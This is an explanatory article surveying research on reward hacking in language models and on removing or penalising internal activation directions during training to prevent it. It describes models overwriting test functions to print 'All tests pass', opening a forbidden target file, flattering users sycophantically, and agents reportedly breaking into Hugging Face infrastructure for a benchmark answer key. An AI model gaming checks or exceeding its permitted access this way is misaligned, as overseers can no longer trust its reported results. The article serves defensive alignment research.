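# Removing internal directions during training to prevent reward hacking

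## Reward hacking, internal directions, and the idea of removing them

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers compute the reward, instead of doing the intended task. For example, Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small language models on LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every unit test, which the function `run_tests()` checked. The models could overwrite this function, though no prompt suggested it. At training step 100, one model, Phi-4-mini, answered a puzzle about a laser in a mirrored room with a few lines of wrong arithmetic and its own version of `run_tests()`, which checks nothing and prints "All tests pass". This answer received the full 3.5 points.

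By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it could still overwrite the function. With the function locked, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without the loophole. Wu and Tang acknowledge that locking the function during training would have prevented this, but they left it unlocked to get a hack they could count. Other loopholes are harder to spot in advance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists cases of frontier models using the test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks and bypassing code evaluators. It also mentions reward hacking as one suggested explanation for an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark.

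The obvious remedies for reward hacking are to fix the reward or have a monitor inspect the model's answers. Another is to intervene on the model's internal activity during training. Behaviours like reward hacking can often be detected along particular directions in that activity, and several groups have tried removing or penalising those directions so that the model does not learn the behaviour.

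### Reward hacking, sycophancy and deception

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*(x,y)$ for what the developers want from an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy they can compute, such as a test result or a score from a model of human preferences. Reward hacking occurs when training makes a model more likely to give answers that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$.

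Reward hacking can be confused with specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming covers any case of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its point, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct on the training data, but the model learns a slightly different goal that shows only in deployment. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, point out that reward hacking, by contrast, is visible during training, which matters because trainers can only intervene on what they can see.

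Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even false ones, and it can be a reward hack. Wong and colleagues built a medical chat environment in which agreeing with the physician's reference answer earns a reward of 1.0 and agreeing with the patient's mistaken guess earns 0.5, and their model learned to agree with the patient. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which optimising for the reward produces more agreement if agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-reward ones.

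But sycophancy can arise without a faulty reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three open model families, on three benchmarks. Models that had only learned to imitate curated answers already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy of the same models after preference training, which raised the score in four of nine comparisons. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers another explanation, that models give too much weight to whatever is in their context, including the user's opinion. "Sycophancy" therefore describes a behaviour whatever its cause, while "reward hacking" describes how a behaviour relates to a reward. An intervention confined to the last stage of training may come too late to prevent sycophancy.

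The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as sending signals that lead a receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the system. The definition doesn't require intent, and it excludes hallucination, where the model gains nothing from the reader's response to false content. A model can hack a reward without deceiving anyone, for instance by openly saying that it has hard-coded the test answers, and it can deceive when no reward is at stake. Wu and Tang also found the two partly separate inside their models. Values along a direction for taking illegitimate shortcuts rose closely with the rate of hacking, while values along a deception direction rose only modestly and overlapped heavily between hacked and honest answers. Removing the deception direction from those models might well not have stopped the hacking.

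### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a list of numbers through the network, and each layer computes a result from the list and adds it to those numbers. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector, typically of thousands of numbers, that the model computes at a given layer and token.

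A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the same space, along which some concept or behaviour varies. Researchers often estimate it by averaging the activations on examples with the concept and subtracting the average on examples without it. To measure how strongly an activation $h$ expresses the concept, they take the dot product $v \cdot h$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, if $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the dot product is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. Subtracting 2.6 times $v$ from $h$ gives $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero. The subtraction doesn't change the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$.

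In a realistic example, Meek and colleagues took 103 long coding sessions of the model Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of them with a successful hack, and computed a direction separating passages where the model hacks from those where it declines to. Readings along this direction became volatile shortly before the model mentioned a hack or carried one out. When they translated the hacking end of the direction into vocabulary, the top words included "trick" and "disguise".

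### Three kinds of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that turn one activation into the next. Each step uses a gradient, which gives the change in the weights that lowers a loss fastest.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model curated answers and raises the probability of each one, token by token. Preference training uses pairs consisting of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Its most common form in this literature, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the margin

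$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The model learns from the differences between the two answers, including differences that nobody meant to teach.

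In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data. It samples answers or sequences of actions, known as rollouts, and a reward function scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

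$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to its size.

Wu and Tang sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. Suppose 15 of them compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and one overwrites the tests and earns 3.5. The mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.26 and the hack gets +3.9. A single hack on a hard problem can therefore be strongly reinforced. A lone correct solution with the same reward would be reinforced equally, because the formula doesn't account for how a rollout earned its score.

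### Where a trainer can intervene

A trainer who has a direction can use it in three places.

- In the activations, the trainer subtracts or adds a component along the direction while the model runs in training, so that the weights adapt to its absence or its artificial presence.
- In the loss or the reward, the trainer adds a penalty when the concept is active or when the output depends on it.
- In the weight gradients, the trainer keeps or deletes the part of each update that lies in a chosen subspace, as Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, do when they project updates onto directions from a short run on clean data.

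All of these differ from steering a finished model, which is what Meek and colleagues do. They cap the reading at a threshold while the model runs, which reduces hacking but doesn't change the weights or what the model has learned. The cap therefore has to stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

### The argument in five premises

The case for removing directions during training needs all of the following to hold.

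1. The behaviour has a direction. There is some evidence for this. Yang and colleagues found sycophancy directions in all three of their model families, and pushing activations along them made the models more or less sycophantic. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) detects reward hacking from the residual stream while the model is still writing.

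2. The direction found is the one the behaviour uses. A good reading shows only that the model represents a concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate this from reliance, the degree to which the output depends on the concept. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without using it in the score. Removing a direction that merely accompanies a hack would leave the hack in place.

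3. Removing the direction in training changes what the model learns. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. When training maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result is $\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If the reward is a sum of parts, one per concept, then an intervention that already accounts for the unwanted part leaves training no reason to learn it. They call this "explaining away" a concept. The decomposition assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, which looks doubtful when overwriting the tests is also what makes the tests pass.

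4. Training does not rebuild the behaviour elsewhere. A constraint on one direction at one layer leaves the others free, and the behaviour may return through them (rerouting). The reading along the original direction could then stay low while the model hacks as before, and a trainer who looked only at that reading would think the method had worked.

5. The cost is acceptable. The same direction may serve honest work, so removing it could make the model worse at the task or at something unrelated. *AI Deception* takes an extreme position on this, that nobody can remove deception from an advanced system without damaging its core intelligence. It offers this as a picture of how reasoning and deception are linked, not as a measurement, and the actual cost has to come from experiments.

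Each premise can fail even if the others hold. An excellent detector of reward hacking may still be useless for shaping a model, and a method may prevent reward hacking by making the model stop attempting hard problems at all.

### Why reward hacking is a hard case

Sometimes an unwanted behaviour is incidental to what the training objective rewards. Fel and colleagues studied a model that became more sycophantic during DPO, even though a judge model found that fewer than 1% of the examples in the dataset looked sycophantic. When they penalised the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction, it learned nearly everything else in the data without becoming more sycophantic.

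A reward hack is different because it is itself a way to earn the reward. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B an arithmetic game where it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The file `target.txt` contained the target, and the instructions forbade opening it. A correct solution earned 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, and less on later ones, so the model earned the most if it knew the target from the start. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the share that solved the game honestly fell to zero.

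Deleting a direction from the activations leaves the file in place, and reading it still earns the reward. Any rollout that reaches the same hack by another internal path gets a positive advantage, so training reinforces that path. Fel and colleagues derive this effect in a small linear model, where a new encoding of a blocked concept grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining error. The pressure to re-encode the concept goes away once something else removes that error, which in a reward-hacking environment has to be success at the task without cheating.

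Models may turn to reward hacking when honest success is scarce. Wu and Tang's models tried to overwrite the tests from the first steps, but they wrote real checks that their own code failed, so they earned a reward of only 0.5. From about step 10 they tried to solve the problems properly. They were still solving few of them by about step 25, when they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but the weaker Llama-3.2-3B still did. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models returned to hacking sooner, and the tighter the limit, the sooner they did.

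Wong and colleagues' coding environment gave their model a strong incentive to hack. The reward is 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests. The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking broke out, so an honest attempt was worth about 1.55 on average, while a working hack was worth 3.5. They calculate that penalties from a monitor with 90% accuracy and random mistakes would lower the value of the hack to 0.8 and the honest attempt to about 1.25, so honest attempts would get more reward. Changing the reward can therefore remove the incentive to hack if the monitor stays accurate, whereas intervening on the activations or gradients leaves the incentive in place and has to keep counteracting it for the rest of training.

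## How a direction is found, and whether it picks out the behaviour

To remove a behaviour, a trainer needs a direction that separates examples of the behaviour from other examples and that the model uses to produce the behaviour. Labelled examples are enough to check the first requirement, but checking the second requires intervening on the model. Several directions that separated labelled examples very well have failed the second check.

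### Difference of means, probes and SAE latents

The simplest estimate is the difference of means,

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept. Dividing $d$ by its length gives the unit vector $v$.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Three hacked answers give $(3,1)$, $(6,4)$ and $(9,7)$, and three honest answers give $(1,1)$, $(4,4)$ and $(7,7)$. The averages are $(6,4)$ and $(4,4)$, so their difference is $d = (2,0)$, which becomes $v = (1,0)$ when scaled to length 1. Hacking adds 2 to the first number. Something unrelated, perhaps the length of the answer, moves both numbers up and down together.

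Researchers often use pairs of examples that match in everything except the concept, so that whatever the two have in common cancels in the subtraction. Yang and colleagues did this for sycophancy with 450 prompts, in each of which a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks a question with options A and B. They compared activations at the answer letter, the only place where the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions differ. In exactly half of the pairs the sycophantic answer was A, so the direction couldn't encode a preference for a letter. A second direction, from 300 other items, had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first. (The cosine is the dot product of two unit vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

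A probe is a classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. The usual choice is logistic regression,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The weights are a vector in activation space, so they also define a direction.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers $z_k$, most of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as

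$$h \approx \sum_k z_k d_k.$$

Each entry $k$ in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a latent with its own direction $d_k$, and $z_k$ measures how active it is. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used an SAE with about 131,000 latents for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Such a dictionary can contain directions nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to work out which ones matter for the behaviour.

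### Why the best detector can be the wrong direction to remove

In the two-number example, the readings along $v$ are 3, 6 and 9 for the hacked answers and 1, 4 and 7 for the honest ones. The two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them. A common measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer has a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest one. The hacked answer has the higher reading in 6 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 67%, compared with 50% for chance.

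A probe could do much better by subtracting the second number from the first. The result is 2 for every hacked answer and 0 for every honest one, which gives an AUC of 100. The probe's weights are proportional to $(1,-1)$. Hacking doesn't affect the second number, and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise in the first.

In this example, $v$ is a better direction for a trainer to remove than the probe's weights, even though the probe detects hacking perfectly. Subtracting the component along $v$ turns both groups into $(0,1)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,7)$, which makes them identical. Subtracting the component along the probe's weights turns the hacked answers into $(2,2)$, $(5,5)$ and $(8,8)$ and leaves the honest ones unchanged, so the averages still differ by $(1,1)$. This removal leaves half of what hacking added to the first number and adds the same amount to the second.

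Fel and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter and the difference of means a pattern, and they argue that the pattern is the better way to specify a concept for training. In real models the two can point in quite different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also depended more on which questions were used for training. When both were computed five times, each time from a different part of the data, the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

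Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this matters for behaviour. They built a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ records how the activations vary within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good detector should. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment in three models, and how far adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour. A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

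In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. But the difference of means wasn't always best. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes had a 27–56% stronger effect, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for detecting and steering. These experiments added directions to finished models, so they are only indirect evidence about removing a direction during training. They are still a good reason not to choose a direction by its accuracy as a detector.

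### A shortcut direction that tracks hacking

Wu and Tang wanted to find a direction without using labelled examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts (taking illegitimate shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated), all on subjects other than coding. One shortcut pair is about a metric that counts closed support tickets. The speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything in the first sentence, and to fix the underlying problem in the second.

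They took the activation at the last token of each sentence, in layers 60–75% of the way through the model, and computed the difference of means from 60 of the pairs. In each of the other 20 pairs, the reading was higher for the sentence with the concept, for all three concepts and at every layer in the range. This is a fairly easy test, since the held-out sentences were constructed in the same way as the rest.

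The harder test was the LeetCode environment, where Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B went from failed hacks to honest attempts to successful hacks in all five random seeds. In one early failure, at step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a function to decide whether two strings are one edit apart, along with a check requiring the answer "no" for "abc" and "abdc". Those strings are one edit apart, so the check was wrong and the hack failed.

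The average reading along the shortcut direction rose only in runs where the models could overwrite the tests. The direction separated hacked rollouts from the others with an AUC of 97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 51 to 57, so the shortcut direction was probably not just measuring a change in style. The deception and evaluation awareness directions tracked hacking less well. Readings along the evaluation awareness direction rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B.

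Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. The wording of the example sentences might also explain the difference. The shortcut examples in their paper all describe someone gaming a metric, an evaluator or a survey, which is almost a definition of reward hacking. Most of the deception examples are about hidden intentions, and a model can print "All tests pass" without representing one.

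Recomputing the directions after reinforcement learning, with and without the loophole, gave cosines of at least 0.99 with the originals. A trainer could therefore compute each direction once and keep using it, at least while nothing in training pushes it to change.

### The same loophole, with a worse result

An independent researcher tried a similar idea in 2026 on Qwen3-4B, again with LeetCode problems and a test function the model could overwrite. The researcher planned to compute a hacking vector from about 20 pairs of hacked and clean solutions, use it to sort rollouts during training, and send the updates from hacks to a part of the model that could be deleted afterwards.

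In the first attempt, the share of hacked answers on 32 test prompts fell from 32% to zero. But a placebo vector, computed from text about vampires and text about werewolves, also cut it to zero, and a random direction cut it to 9%. The fault was in the training data. To save computing time, the researcher had added about four hacked answers from another model to each batch of 32 for the first 30 steps. The vectors only had to separate that model's writing from Qwen's, which almost any meaningful direction could do.

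For a fairer test, the researcher trained without the added answers, saved the first checkpoint that produced both a hack and a correct solution, and used each direction to classify rollouts that the model had written itself. The score combined precision $P$, the share of flagged rollouts that really were hacks, with recall $R$, the share of hacks that the direction flagged:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

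Precision matters more in this version, because wrongly flagging an honest answer would send useful learning to the part marked for deletion. The researcher tried the directions in the residual stream, the weight gradients and two points in the adapters, the small sets of added weights that training adjusted.

| Source of the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Inside the adapter | Adapter output |
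|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No direction made without labels scored as high as 0.5. In the residual stream, these directions did only slightly better than the placebo, while a direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. The activations therefore contained usable information about hacking that the directions made from pairs mostly missed. In the adapters, directions made from the model-written pairs matched or beat those fitted to the true labels, which suggests that the adapter scores are noisy. The researcher had more success using a hacking vector to set the adapters' starting weights.

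### What could explain the disagreement

The gap between an AUC of 97 and an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.37 is smaller than it looks, because AUC doesn't depend on how common hacks are, while $F_{0.5}$ does. If the readings for hacks and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 97, a threshold that catches 90% of hacks also wrongly flags about 8% of honest answers. Among 1,000 rollouts with 500 hacks, $F_{0.5}$ would be about 0.91. With only 50 hacks, the same threshold would flag 45 hacks and 76 honest answers, and $F_{0.5}$ would fall to 0.42.

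But a stricter threshold that caught only half of the 50 hacks would wrongly flag about four honest answers and score about 0.75. The metric alone therefore explains the gap only if hacks were very rare or the threshold was badly chosen.

The timing of the tests probably matters more. Wu and Tang's successful hacks come mostly from after step 25, when the models had settled on replacing the whole test function with print statements. The Qwen3-4B test used the first checkpoint with any hacks, and some of its rollouts mixed hacking with real attempts. A direction might detect hacking once it is established but miss it when it first appears. That would be a serious weakness for prevention, since a trainer has to act before the hack takes over.

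Differences in who wrote the rollouts explain why the placebo worked in the first Qwen3-4B experiment, but they don't explain the disagreement with Wu and Tang, who also used rollouts from the model being trained. The choice of model could be part of the reason. Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B because these models predate the routine use of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, whereas Qwen3-4B had already been trained that way. However, when Wu and Tang used the shortcut direction to lower the rewards of suspect rollouts, hacking fell in Qwen3-4B too.

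The sentences used in the pairs are another possible cause. Wu and Tang's pairs state an intention in plain words, while the Qwen3-4B vectors in the table came from pairs of code. But the independent researcher had also tried philosophical pairs and pairs of thoughts, and the coding pairs did best. Scoring both kinds of direction on the same early rollouts, along with the vampire placebo, would help show whether the choice of sentences is the cause.

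### Screening directions by what they cause

Even a direction that detects every hack might accompany hacking without causing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included a causal test when selecting SAE latents. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. They compared a base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a copy fine-tuned on incorrect financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40%.

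They first ran both models on 44 prompts about general misbehaviour and measured how far the average activity of each latent had shifted. They kept the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases. Many of these could be side effects of fine-tuning, so they next tested whether each one could induce and repair the behaviour. They pushed the base model along the latent's direction, the way fine-tuning had moved it, and checked whether misalignment appeared. Then they pushed the misaligned copy the opposite way and checked whether misalignment went away. If $M(\alpha)$ is the rate of misaligned answers under a push of strength $\alpha$, a latent's score is

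$$\big[M_{\text{base}}(\alpha_{\text{induce}}) - M_{\text{base}}(0)\big] + \big[M_{\text{mis}}(0) - M_{\text{mis}}(\alpha_{\text{repair}})\big].$$

A latent would score 35 points if it raised misalignment in the base model from 0% to 20% and lowered it in the misaligned copy from 40% to 25%. They shortlisted the best 40 from each group of 250.

Steering any model strongly enough makes its output incoherent, and incoherent answers rarely count as misaligned. For each shortlisted latent, they therefore tested a range of strengths and used the strongest that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They ranked the latents again at those strengths and selected 20. For the set used in most of their experiments, they required each latent both to induce and to repair misalignment, then ranked by repair alone. This selection method made no meaningful difference to the results.

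Penalising the 20 selected latents during fine-tuning sharply reduced misalignment. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 with the largest shifts, without screening them with the causal test, reduced it only partly. Many of the latents that changed most during fine-tuning were evidently not responsible for the behaviour.

The method requires a copy of the model that already misbehaves. For reward hacking, this would mean letting one training run learn to reward hack, finding the latents responsible and starting again. A trainer could do that for a known loophole, but closing the loophole would usually be easier. The method would be more useful if the same latents also worked for behaviour the trainer hasn't seen. This may be possible, since the latents found using bad financial advice also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data.

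### Sycophancy and cheating under intervention

A direction that detects a behaviour accurately may give little control over it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied sycophancy in models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream detected this behaviour with 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream along the probe's direction barely changed it. The model abandoned 41.2% of its correct answers with steering, compared with 40.7% without.

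Steering attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, worked better. Steering a small set of heads in the middle layers lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Random directions in the heads gave 45.1% in Gemma and 42.7% in Llama, so about a third of the improvement in Llama came from disturbing the heads, whatever the direction. The selected heads attended most to the later part of the conversation, where the user objects.

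Sycophancy may still have a usable direction in the residual stream, despite the result from Genadi and colleagues. They steered with the probe's weights, which may be far from the difference of means, and Yang and colleagues did change sycophancy by pushing the residual stream along a difference of means, though the effect varied between models. On 20 open-ended prompts, with sycophancy scored from 0 to 100, a push towards sycophancy raised the score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. A push away, which is the relevant one for a trainer who wants to remove sycophancy, lowered the score by 6.2 points in SmolLM3, 5.2 in Tülu 3 and 11.0 in OLMo 3, and only the drop in OLMo 3 was more than twice its standard error.

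A direction can also be statistically significant even though removing it has no effect on behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing a direction for giving in to users from each of three models. The directions had validation scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778, and only removing the highest-scoring one changed behaviour, lowering the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Yet even the lowest-scoring direction, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, had comfortably passed a test against shuffled labels.

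The UC San Diego thesis *Steering Away From Shortcuts* reports a causal test of a direction for cheating in code. It uses ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them only by breaking the instructions. Subtracting the direction throughout the model's run lowered the cheating rate from 7.8% to 1.0% on 103 tasks, but also lowered the rate of legitimate solutions from 23.3% to 13.5%. Subtracting it only while the model processed the prompt lowered cheating to 3.8% and legitimate solutions to 12.6%.

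In the second case both rates fell by about half, which is what general damage to the model's coding ability would produce. The first case is better evidence of a direction specific to cheating, because cheating fell by 87% and legitimate solutions by 42%, but that 87% is a drop from only about eight cheating cases to one. The direction was also spread across layers, and effective suppression required intervening on several at once, so removing it at a single layer during training might achieve little.

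A direction can have a strong effect even when it is hard to say what it represents. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a difference-of-means direction for Qwen3.6-27B, computed from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model favour its score over the quality of the answer in one test of reward hacking, and made it more likely to kill in a text adventure. On ImpossibleBench, though, steering towards the human increased hacking.

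A reader pointed out that the pairs varied both who grades and whether the grade depends on correctness or overall quality. When the reader separated the two, the direction for who grades accounted for most of the change in reward hacking. At low strength, the direction for what the grade depends on accounted for the change in a scenario where the model could leak information. At three times that strength, even adding a random direction moved the leaking rate to 94% with one sign and 48% with the other, so a large effect in that scenario is weak evidence about the direction that produced it.

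## Removing a direction from the activations during training

The most direct way to use a hacking direction is to delete it from the activations during training, so that the model has to learn its task without it. Whether this keeps the model from learning the hack depends on which parts of training use the deletion and how the rest of the network compensates.

### The operation and its gradient

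Directional ablation replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

the same subtraction as in the earlier three-number example. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, it turns $h = (3, 1)$, which has a reading of 2.6, into $(1.44, -1.08)$. The activation $(6, 5)$ has a reading of 7.6, and it also ends up at $(1.44, -1.08)$, because it differs from $(3, 1)$ only along $v$. The next layer receives the same numbers in both cases, so it can't tell how strongly the concept was present.

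Some concepts take up several directions. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the trainer can remove all of them at once with

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

Here $Q^\top h$ gives the component of $h$ along each column of $Q$, and multiplying by $Q$ turns these components back into a vector to subtract from $h$. If the columns were not orthogonal, the subtraction would count any overlap between them twice.

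Ablation also changes what the earlier layers learn. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$. Since $h' = (I - vv^\top)h$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (I - vv^\top)\,g = g - (g \cdot v)\,v.$$

The gradient loses its component along $v$, just as the activation did. If $g = (2, 1)$, then $g \cdot v = 2$, and the gradient that passes back is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. Changing $h$ along $v$ doesn't change $h'$, so the loss doesn't train the earlier layers to raise or lower the reading at that point.

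The reading can still drift, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each entry of a weight gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, this turns an update proportional to $(0.8, -0.6)$ into one proportional to about $(1, -1)$, whose dot product with $v$ is −0.2. The drift has no effect while the ablation is on, but its effect appears when the trainer lifts the ablation. An earlier layer can also write along $v$, and another can copy the result into a different direction before the activation reaches the ablation.

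### Layers after the ablation

Later layers can write $v$ back into the residual stream. If the next layer in the example adds $(0.3, 0.4)$, the activation becomes $(1.74, -0.68)$ and its reading along $v$ is 0.5 again. The gradient reaching this layer's weights still has its component along $v$, so the layer can learn during training to write $v$ back whenever that lowers the loss.

A later layer can recover a removed concept only if the remaining directions carry some trace of it, and they usually do. Fel and colleagues saw this in an image model. After they erased a concept at one layer with LEACE, a more thorough linear method, linear probes could barely detect it there but could detect it again within two layers.

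A trainer can respond by ablating $v$ at every later layer too, or by freezing the later layers so that they can't adapt. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers while applying a penalty at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, and could then suppress misalignment strongly with little increase in incoherent answers. The problem doesn't arise at the end of a network, where no layers follow. *HARVE* (2026), for example, removes hacking directions from the weight vector that turns a reward model's final activation into a score. Ablating $v$ at every layer of a language model stops $v$ itself from coming back, but the hack could still use other directions.

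### Four ways to place the ablation

In supervised fine-tuning the answers are fixed, so the trainer only has to decide whether to keep the ablation at deployment. Reinforcement learning has two stages, and the trainer can ablate the direction in each one separately. The model first generates rollouts, and then the training program runs the model over them again to compute their probabilities and the gradient.

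If the ablation is on only while the model generates rollouts, the update changes the ordinary model, with $v$ available, and trains it to imitate whatever earned a high reward under ablation. The model has no hacks to imitate if the ablation prevents all of them, but training reinforces any that get through. Because the model can use $v$ during the update, it may then learn to hack using the direction that the trainer meant to block.

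If $v$ is ablated only in the update's forward pass, the model generates rollouts normally, including hacks. Training then raises the probability that the ablated model gives to those hacks. This looks like the worst choice for preventing reward hacking, because it directly trains the model to hack without $v$.

Ablating $v$ during both rollouts and updates removes the mismatch, because training then updates the same model that wrote the rollouts. A trainer who stops ablating $v$ at deployment hopes that the model has learned the task without $v$, and that $v$ will again do what it did in the starting model. But the later layers have adapted to activations with no component along $v$, and training never evaluated the new weights with $v$ present.

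Keeping the ablation in place at deployment avoids that risk. The deployed model is the same one that was rewarded in training, so tests run during training apply to it directly. However, the model permanently loses the use of $v$, even for legitimate purposes. It also keeps any hack it learned without using $v$.

Partly suppressing hacks in the rollouts weakens the training signal towards hacking by less than it reduces the number of hacks, because GRPO gives rare successes more weight. With Wu and Tang's rewards, if 8 of 16 rollouts hack and the rest compile but fail, each hack has an advantage of 1, for a total of 8. If ablation leaves only one hack, its advantage is 3.9, so removing seven-eighths of the hacks removes only about half of their total advantage.

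### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The best-known proposal of this kind is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method for supervised training that Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025. The description and results here come from later papers, not the original.

As *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes it, CAFT first compares the residual stream before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the task, then breaks the differences into their main components or into SAE latents. A person or another model reads the text that most activates each one and picks the components or latents that match the unwanted concept. The trainer then fine-tunes the model with the chosen subspace ablated at three layers, in both the forward and backward passes, and removes the ablation at deployment.

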